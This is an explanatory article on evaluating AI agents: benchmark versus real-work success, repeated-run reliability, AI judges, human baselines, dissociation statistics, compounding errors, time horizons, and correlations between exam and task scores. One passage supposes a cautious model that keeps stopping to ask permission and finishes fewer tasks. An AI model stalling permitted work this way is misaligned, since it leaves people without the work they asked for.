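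Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR does not regard the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and a second chance. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. But someone who took a 60% test score to mean that the agent could resolve 60% of their issues unaided would have been much too optimistic.

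Users' opinions can differ from test results too. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4 on seven coding benchmarks, and GPT-5 did better on six. But users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven matching kinds of everyday work. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, and the team used a statistical model to make up for the missing ratings.

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so testers increasingly use another AI model as the judge. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human reviewers on older models. But it scored two newer models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% (human reviewers gave 6.3%) and Opus 4.8 18.8% (human reviewers gave 8.3%). One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture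 made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which is the kind of work agents still do badly. The AI judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.90, so it could be used to compare them.

### One success and five in a row

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that an agent completes in a single try, often called pass@1. Two other measures use several tries at each task. Under pass@k, the agent gets credit if at least one of k runs succeeds. Under pass^k, it gets credit only if all k runs succeed. If every run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

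pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2⁵) of succeeding at least once in five runs, but a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding in all five. A company could truthfully advertise either figure. The first is useful when someone can pick out a successful attempt, for example by running a program's tests. The shop needs the second because it can't issue a refund five times and choose the best attempt.

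| Success on one run | All 5 runs succeed | All 20 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

An agent that averages 80% over many tasks usually does better on some than on others, which makes it more consistent than the table suggests. Suppose it always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half. It still averages 80%, but it will succeed on all five runs for 54% of the tasks. If it always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and never on the rest, it will succeed on all five runs for 80% of them. The lowest possible share for an agent that averages 80% is 33%, provided the runs on each task are independent. A tester has to repeat the tasks to find out where the agent falls between 33% and 80%.

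If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs at a task, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5, the chance that five runs all succeed, is 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power gives 33%. This second method gives estimates that are too high on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the fifth power more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. A few runs without a failure are also weak evidence of reliability. An agent that fails 45% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row, and it takes about 300 runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

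Even so, many tests run each task only once. Artificial Analysis runs four of the nine tests in its main index once and the others three or five times, and it usually reports the average even when it repeats a test. One of its additional tests, in which agents analyse data by writing code, does use pass^5. A single run over hundreds of tasks can give a reliable average, but it can't show whether an agent that completed a particular task would do so again.

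*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark, released by Google researchers in November, has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and the variants in a group. The best model scored 92% on this stricter measure, and the weakest of the 12 models charted scored 19%. When one success was enough, all 12 got at least 98% of the groups right, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

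Kelly and colleagues built each group of questions from one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores probably exaggerate how often models slip on easy questions. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved reading an image, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. An agent that works from screenshots can click the wrong button if it misreads an image. Humanity's First Exam is also a verbal test, and Kelly and colleagues deliberately left out tools so that the results would depend on the model alone.

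### The human baseline

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same tasks. In METR's study, reviewers approved only 68% of patches that real projects had accepted, so an agent with a 60% approval rate, which sounds mediocre, would have been close to the human level.

A badly chosen human baseline distorts the comparison with the agent, even though the agent's score doesn't change. The agent looks better than it is when compared with untrained or hurried people, and worse when it gets one attempt while experts may ask questions and revise their work. Some benchmarks have no human baseline. *Automating ML for Science* compares its agents with published results and with simple tuning of the existing methods, but lists the lack of a baseline from human researchers as its main gap.

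Another test is whether an employer would accept the work. Hong and colleagues marked models against the standards that Epoch AI applies to its own staff, on tasks such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgement. For example, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even though it had many examples of the institute's style to follow. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two in its title, and again none met the standard.

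### Recent scores on realistic work

Four benchmarks have tasks that are closer than most to work someone would pay for. Their scores vary widely, largely because they use different tasks and define success differently.

| Benchmark | Work | Compared with | Leading score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, including 3D models, video and architecture | A paid professional's version, judged by people | 15.8% at least as good (Claude Fable 5) | July 2026 |
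| GDPval | Documents, spreadsheets and other office work from 44 occupations | An experienced professional's version, judged by experts | 83% at least as good (GPT-5.4) | March 2026 |
| MirrorCode | Rebuilding existing programs from scratch | The original program | 56% | July 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 long tasks from 55 sub-industries | Hidden reference answers, marked by program | 45.9% completed (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Late 2026 |

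The projects in the Remote Labor Index were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Better models explain only part of the later rise to 15.8%, because the agents also got better scaffolds, the reviewing agent and more resources. The first reports put Fable 5's score at 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, and that the score would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the remaining ones.

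When OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported the 83% for GPT-5.4 six months later, and newer models have come out since. GDPval's tasks are well specified and come with the files needed to do them, and most of the results are documents that a model can produce by writing text or code. The Remote Labor Index includes animation, music and 3D design, which require specialised programs and artistic judgement. The gap between 83% and 15.8% is therefore mostly a difference between kinds of work. Artificial Analysis runs 220 of the GDPval tasks and has AI judges compare two models' work at a time. It uses the comparisons to give each model a chess-style rating, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1,600. The ratings show which model does better work, but not whether an employer would accept any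 of it.

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, is the longest of the four. Agents may work for weeks without help, and some of the programs they have to rebuild have tens of thousands of lines. Two weeks after the launch, the best score was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI calls the setting highly structured. The task suits agents unusually well because the original program shows what the new one should do, whereas an agent working for a client who is unsure what she wants has no such reference.

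Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* puts Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 points ahead of the next two models, a lead of three tasks out of 122. The standard error is about 4.5 points, so the order at the top is uncertain. With partial credit, Gemini's score rises from 45.9% to 77.4%. Whether partial credit makes sense depends on the task. One task is to lay out a circuit board, which may not work at all if one connection is missing. Another is to extract figures from a company's annual report, where a person could use most of the figures and correct the rest.

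Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. Steering would include choosing between two acceptable designs or telling the agent what to build next, so the 88% is not a failure rate.

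## Telling a dissociation from a harder task

Suppose a system answers 90% of the questions about a job correctly but completes only 40% of the tasks. It may know the work but be unable to do it, as FP could explain a corkscrew but not mime using one. Or the tasks may be harder than the questions, just as a student can score 90% in spelling and 40% in calculus without having lost an ability. To call the gap a dissociation, a tester has to show that it is larger than chance and the difference in difficulty would produce.

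### Comparing one patient with ten healthy people

Neuropsychologists judge difficulty by giving healthy people the same tests. With a very large control group, they could just count how many standard deviations the patient is from the average. But control groups are usually small, and the mean and standard deviation of ten people are rough estimates. In 1998, John Crawford and David Howell proposed a t-test for this situation:

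t = (x − M) / (s √((n + 1)/n))

Here x is the patient's score, M and s are the mean and standard deviation of the controls' scores, and n is the number of controls. The factor √((n + 1)/n) allows for the uncertainty in the control mean. If the patient came from the same population as the controls, the patient's score would have variance σ² and the control mean would have variance σ²/n, so their difference would have variance σ²(1 + 1/n).

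FP made 13 errors in 17 mimes, while the ten controls averaged 1.9 errors with a standard deviation of 1.1. This gives

t = (13 − 1.9) / (1.1 × √1.1) ≈ 9.6

With n − 1 = 9 degrees of freedom, a t value beyond 2.26 is significant at the 5% level. Valério and colleagues report 9.5, which they calculated from FP's score rather than his number of errors. The test assumes that the controls' scores are normally distributed. Error counts close to zero cannot be exactly normal, but this hardly matters when t is so large.

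The small-sample correction matters more in borderline cases. If a patient scores two standard deviations below the mean of ten controls, the estimated share of healthy people who would do as badly is about 2% using the normal curve and about 4% using the t-test.

### Testing the difference between two scores

A low score on one test and a normal score on another are not enough for a dissociation. A patient might fall just below the cut-off on miming and just above it on the questions, with hardly any difference between the two. Crawford and his colleagues therefore added a requirement that the difference itself be unusual among healthy people. To test this, the researcher converts each score to a z-score, the number of control standard deviations from the control mean. In its simpler form, the test is

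t = (z₁ − z₂) / √((2 − 2r)(n + 1)/n)

where r is the correlation between the controls' scores on the two tasks. If healthy people who do well on one task also do well on the other, r is high, and even a small difference is unusual. Valério and colleagues used a revised version that also allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviations.

In the published results, LS scored about 0.7 standard deviations below the controls on miming and 3.7 below on the questions about handling. The simpler formula gives a t of about 2.0 with r = 0 and 4.4 with r = 0.8. The revised test gave a t of 1.86 for LS and 6.3 for FP. LS's result is significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes the researchers had predicted the direction of the difference. A two-tailed test would give a p of about .10.

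The controls scored 89% on miming and 80% on the handling questions, so FP failed the task that healthy people found easier. This rules out the simplest explanation, that FP failed at miming because it is generally harder. However, brain damage might reduce some general resource, such as attention, and miming might need more of it than the questions do. Healthy people would have enough of it that the extra demand would not lower their scores.

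### What a double dissociation adds

If both tasks drew on one resource and miming needed more of it, mild damage would impair only miming and severe damage would impair both. No patient would fail the questions but pass the mimes. LS did, so her result matters a great deal to the argument, even though it is much weaker statistically than FP's.

In "Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes" (1988), the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner pointed out that this reasoning assumes both scores rise with the resource. If one score rises and the other falls, a single quantity can produce opposite patterns in two cases. It is hard to think of a quantity that would improve someone's miming while harming their knowledge of how to handle tools, but it is easier to think of one that would have opposite effects on an AI system's scores. For example, a model trained to be more cautious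 may do better on questions about risk but finish fewer tasks because it keeps stopping to ask for permission. Two models that differed only in caution would then look like a double dissociation.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a stricter pattern they called a reversed association, which needs at least three cases. Suppose system A scores 60% on questions and 30% on tasks, B scores 80% and 60%, and C scores 90% and 40%. Both scores rise from A to B, but from B to C the question score rises while the task score falls. No single quantity can produce this pattern if each score always rises, or always falls, as that quantity increases. The differences must still be larger than chance would produce.

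They also objected that researchers call an ability spared when they have failed to find a deficit, which is weaker than showing that there is none. FP got 12 of 14 handling questions right, but a test that short could easily miss a mild loss. In a later paper, "What can we infer from double dissociations?" (2003), they questioned drawing conclusions about mental functions from test results, since few tests depend on only one function. Max Coltheart and Martin Davies replied that a double dissociation can be good evidence that two functions are separate, without having to prove it, if separate functions explain the results better than the alternatives do.

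### Choosing controls for an AI system

An AI system does not belong to a population of healthy systems, so a tester has to decide what to compare it with. Skilled people are one option. The table below applies the two t-tests to a system that scores 90% on questions and 40% on tasks. The human baselines are all invented, and each assumes ten people and a correlation of 0.5 between their two scores.

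| Invented baseline | People on questions: mean (SD) | People on tasks: mean (SD) | System's t on questions | System's t on tasks | t for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks hard for people | 88% (6) | 45% (10) | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Tasks easy for people | 85% (6) | 88% (7) | 0.8 | −6.5 | 7.3 |

The system scores 90% on the questions and 40% on the tasks in both rows. In the first row, people have almost the same gap, so the tasks are probably just harder. In the second, people find the tasks slightly easier than the questions, so the system's gap needs another explanation.

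The p-values are less informative for a language model than for a patient. FP presumably resembled the controls before he became ill, but a language model never did. A large t shows that the system performs unusually poorly on the tasks compared with people, but the cause might be a poor view of the screen rather than a failure to apply its knowledge.

A second option is to compare a model with other models. This shows whether its gap is unusual for a model, but it cannot reveal a weakness that all models share. Models from the same developer also tend to have similar training, so testing ten of them is much less informative than testing ten unrelated people.

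The tester can also compare a system with itself, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did by giving models the same tasks to plan in writing and to carry out through tools. This avoids many differences in content, although the two versions may still differ in length.

### How small errors add up

A task is often harder than a question just because it has more steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

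To find the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln p = ln 0.5, so

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 80% | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 2 | 7 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 4 | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 | 693 |
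| 99.99% | 99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so dividing the error rate by ten makes the manageable length about ten times longer. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a written test of single steps, but it could turn an agent that usually fails a 100-step job into one that usually completes it.

Compounding errors could also account for the whole gap in the opening example. A system that gets 90% of single questions right, and is equally accurate at each step of a task, will complete a nine-step task 39% of the time.

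The formula underestimates the agent's success rate if the agent can notice and undo its mistakes. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors has, in effect, 99.9% accuracy. As with success over repeated runs, the formula also underestimates the success rate if errors are concentrated in certain tasks. With 99.9% accuracy per step on half the tasks and 98.1% on the other half, the agent completes 53% of the 100-step tasks, compared with the 37% the formula gives for its average accuracy of 99%. The formula overestimates the success rate if the agent becomes less accurate as the task goes on.

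### Execution with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models stay accurate over a long task when they are given the plan and the knowledge they need. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

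The models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had an error-free total in fewer than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have stayed above half for 68 turns. Larger models lasted longer, even though the task required no extra knowledge.

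Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the text had some effect. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

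Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Asking models to check their own answers did not solve the problem. Removing the earlier turns from view helped, so developers can reduce the effect this way when each step needs only the current state.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewards correct results, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern. They also worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

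Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. The team measured how many words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake in every 10,000 steps. These were the leading models of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

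Sinha and colleagues argue that such failures show a weakness in execution and should not count as evidence that a model cannot reason, and they apply this argument to the Tower of Hanoi dispute. Their experiment supports the claim about execution well, because the models had nothing to work out. It is a less complete guide to agents' everyday work, because the sums offer no choice of action and a model that corrected an earlier mistake would still count as having failed. They accept that doing well on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

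The experiment suggests first measuring p, the agent's accuracy on single steps. If its success rate on a full task of n steps is close to pⁿ, compounding errors are enough to explain its failures. If the rate is much lower, something else is going wrong, such as self-conditioning or harder steps later in the task.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

Most real tasks do not divide into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long people need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human working time of tasks that the model should complete half the time. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that can be written as

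P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, which makes b about 0.86. The curve predicts 97% success on two-minute tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. Both figures are for carrying out tasks, so a gap as large as 90% versus 40% can arise without any difference between explaining and doing. If the exam questions take people two minutes each and the tasks take them four hours, a tester should expect a large gap.

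The horizon does not measure how long an agent can work without help, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR excludes work that divides into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. By that rule, adding up 2,000 numbers would not be a long task.

In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after that, reached about 12, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model completed nearly all the tasks METR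 had. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks. The human times are also less certain for long tasks. Of the 31 long tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the times for the rest.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that required judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

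Human time is only a rough measure of how hard a task is for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Above and below that range, it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so tasks of similar length clearly differ in some other way that affects whether the model succeeds.

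The horizons also depend on how METR treats the human data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Estimates disagree most about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. The horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These horizons are estimates from a general index of AI capability, not direct measurements by METR, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, as Naam discusses. But the direction of the difference fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR's tasks come with clear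 instructions and automatic scoring, while ordinary work often depends on earlier conversations and other people. A tester who matches questions and tasks only by how long they take people may therefore still be comparing easy questions with hard tasks.

### Locating the failure

Even when a gap is too large for difficulty to explain, the tester needs to know which part of the work went wrong. One way to find out is to give the agent a correct plan, as Gan and colleagues did with WebArena tasks. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave web agents plans drawn from experts' notes on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the GameStop nearest to a given postcode and setting it as the home store. Even with these plans, the best agent, built on the small model GPT-5 nano, completed only 36.4% of the tasks. Agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash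 completed 29.2% and 17.3%.

About a third of the GPT-5 nano agent's actions changed nothing on the page. When it went straight to a web address, the page did not exist 32% of the time. Some errors depended on how it had to express an action. When it had to write out the action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it picked from a numbered list. Even with the list, it often picked arbitrarily when unsure.

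Aghzal and colleagues conclude that low-level execution is the main bottleneck. This is reasonable for these models, but the plans averaged only three broad steps, and the agent still had to work out how to do each one. Letting it revise its plan once, after exploring the site, also improved results substantially, so planning was still part of the problem. Compounding errors probably contributed too. The agent took about seven actions per task on average, so 87% accuracy per action would produce roughly the 38.5% completion rate it achieved with human plans. GPT-5 nano judged all the results, including its own. The models were small and cheap, and stronger agents might use the same plans much better.

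A plan cannot show whether an agent has understood a changing situation. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), agents managed a simulated company's finances. GPT-5.4 checked the company's position only once, at the start. Qwen3.5-397B kept making forecasts but rarely acted on them, and did no better. Someone who saw only the final accounts could not have told these failures apart.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) presents a test designed to distinguish misreading a situation from responding badly to it. The agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. It must use a weekly report to infer six conditions that affect its costs, such as port congestion and demand. Sea freight costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. With every order, the agent must write down its assessment of the situation.

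The team compared each agent's total cost with the costs of two programs. One follows a simple restocking rule and ignores all the warning signs. The other sees the same reports as the agent, calculates the probability of each hidden condition, and picks the cheapest response it can find. The skill score is

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of better program)

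so 0 means the agent did no better than the simple rule and 1 means it matched the better program. In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the better program averaged $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, for a score of 0.26.

| Model | Problems it identified | Average delay | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 |
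| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 |

The four models identified problems about equally well, but their losses differed greatly. Grok and DeepSeek did worse on average than a rule that ignored every warning. They were slightly quicker to name the problems they identified, so slow detection cannot explain their losses.

Models failed both by doing too little and by doing too much. In one run, Claude recognised that a port was congested but counted the 104 units in transit, many of them stuck behind the congestion, as stock it could soon use. It ordered nothing and was then out of stock for four weeks in a row. In another run, DeepSeek correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure. It then locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew in extra stock and ordered 80 more units, although it had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week.

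Deb and Krishnan attribute these losses to a gap between knowing and doing. Their test comes closer to isolating that gap than the final cost alone, but it does not fully separate failures to understand from failures to act. A model got credit for understanding a problem if it named it, even if it misjudged how long the problem would last. The better program knew the exact probabilities that governed each disruption, while the models had only a description in words. Claude's error at the port was also partly a failure to understand, because it had not worked out what the congestion meant for its stock.

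Difficulty also affects one of the study's measures, how often a model runs short of stock in weeks when it has correctly named a problem. Claude ran short in 34% of those weeks but in only 19% of the troubled weeks when it had missed the problem, and the other three models showed the same pattern. Severe disruptions are easier to notice and harder to cope with, so some of the apparent gap between knowing and doing comes from harder weeks.

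## Predicting agents' task scores from question-answering scores

Question-answering scores can help predict task scores if models that answer better also complete more tasks, even when agents complete far fewer tasks than their answers suggest. Testers would save a lot of money if such predictions were reliable. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) estimate in *PACE* that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified costs $1.19 per task, or about $600 for all 500, while most of the exam-style questions they priced cost less than two cents each. But published correlations between the two kinds of test range from below zero to about 0.9.

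### Weak correlations and strong ones

In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) found that models' scores on question benchmarks and agent benchmarks were generally weakly correlated, with most of the correlations negative. They used published scores for a dozen models, including DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. The question benchmarks covered knowledge (such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam), mathematics (such as GSM8K, which consists of school problems) and short programming exercises (EvalPlus). The agent benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (in which the agent works by typing commands) and the shop and airline parts of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

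*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that ten models' scores on questions about long documents correlated only weakly with their scores as agents, and hardly at all in coding and tool use.

Epoch AI found much closer agreement between benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks (its method notes say 15), the median rank correlation was 0.73. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so 1 means the same order on both tests and −1 means the reverse. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. However, the categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the 0.68 doesn't measure how closely verbal tests agree with execution tests.

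Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared those two kinds. They gave 20 models questions from MMLU and from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and combined the results into one score. Its rank correlation with success on 40 of τ²-bench's shop tasks was 0.60. If this is treated as an ordinary correlation, the question score explains 36% of the variance in task success, whereas cognitive tests explain 23% of the variance in patients' daily functioning. A model in the top half on the questions would have about a 70% chance of being in the top half on the tasks.

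The link looks closer still in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including two for agents, Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench. It used factor analysis, which estimates hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Its correlation with a benchmark, called the benchmark's loading, was 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, 0.834 for Terminal-Bench and 0.818 for τ²-bench. If GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench have only this factor in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, 0.79.

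### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Most of the models in Qin and colleagues' comparison scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, while their scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from about 20 to over 60. When a question benchmark is this close to saturation, the small differences between models depend heavily on a few hard or faulty questions and on how each company ran the test.

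A narrow range of scores also lowers the correlation. If the correlation across all models is 0.73, it falls to about 0.26 in a group whose question scores vary a quarter as much. In a sample of ten such models, the measured correlation would be negative about a quarter of the time. The negative results are also not independent, because nearly every comparison includes the same models and a few unusual ones can affect them all.

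Wang and colleagues found that a small sample can mislead when they compared two safety benchmarks. The rank correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. When they drew sets of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation, positive or negative, of at least 0.5 in size.

Qin and colleagues also took the question scores from base models, which have only learned to continue text, and the agent scores from finished versions of the same models, which have had further training to follow instructions and use tools. That training can make a model a much better agent without changing the base model's question score. The study was designed to help developers judge a model before this training, and its weak correlations give them good reason to be cautious. The correlations are poorer evidence for buyers, who can put the questions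 to the finished model.

The high correlations could arise simply because newer models tend to be better at everything. Suppose question scores and task scores each have a correlation of 0.85 with release date and are otherwise unrelated. They would then correlate with each other at 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, almost the same as Epoch AI's median. But the correlation would be zero among models released in the same month, and buyers usually choose among models of about the same age.

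Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. Nobody has yet published the most useful figure for a buyer, the correlation between question-answering scores and task scores across many finished models of similar age.

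The correlation also depends on how closely the questions match the task. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) adapts 1,000 examples from 23 existing datasets into multiple-choice questions about situations agents face, such as where to click on a screenshot or which way a robot should move. For 12 models, the spatial planning questions gave nearly the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.895) as SpatialWorld, a benchmark in which agents act in simulated spaces. Rankings from the other four areas, such as games and web pages, matched SpatialWorld's less closely.

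Qin and colleagues tried the same approach. They took records of successful agent runs, showed a model the first few steps, and asked it to choose the next plan or write the next command. The base models' scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with the finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. But some of the questions come from a collection closely related to SWE-bench Verified. The comparison also left out four of the original models because they have no public base version. One of them, Qwen3-235B, had the highest MMLU score but did poorly on Terminal-Bench, so leaving out these four might have raised the correlation even without better questions.

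### One general factor and a smaller one

If a single ability determined every score, a good set of exam questions would be enough to predict how well a model works as an agent. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, examines how much of the variation in scores a single factor can explain. It uses principal component analysis, which forms weighted sums of the benchmark scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component captured about half of the variance. All its weights were positive, and those for GPQA Diamond (0.30), which consists of questions, and SWE-bench Verified (0.23), which consists of coding tasks, were similar. A model that scores high on this component therefore tends to do well on both questions and tasks.

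The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant compared with random data. Its largest positive weights were on benchmarks that test agents on simulated office work, operating a computer, and playing the factory-building game Factorio. Its largest negative weights were on tests of vision and on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The five models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Two models with the same general score could therefore perform differently as agents, depending on what their developers had concentrated on.

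Many models had no score on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the five most similar models. This tends to make models look more alike than they are, and may have hidden some of the differences between performance on agent work and on exams.

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the large first component. Models may have one deep ability that improves everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Both would produce similar correlations today. But if the second explanation is right, question scores predict task scores only while developers keep improving both. If a company trained its next model mainly on exam questions, that model's question scores would no longer predict its task scores. The second component is slight evidence for this explanation.

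### Right order, wrong level

A question benchmark can rank agents perfectly and still be badly wrong about how many tasks each will complete. In this invented example, five systems have the same order on both tests, so the rank correlation is 1:

| System | Question score | Task score | Task score predicted by a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 1% |
| B | 70% | 12% | 15% |
| C | 80% | 25% | 29% |
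| D | 90% | 40% | 43% |
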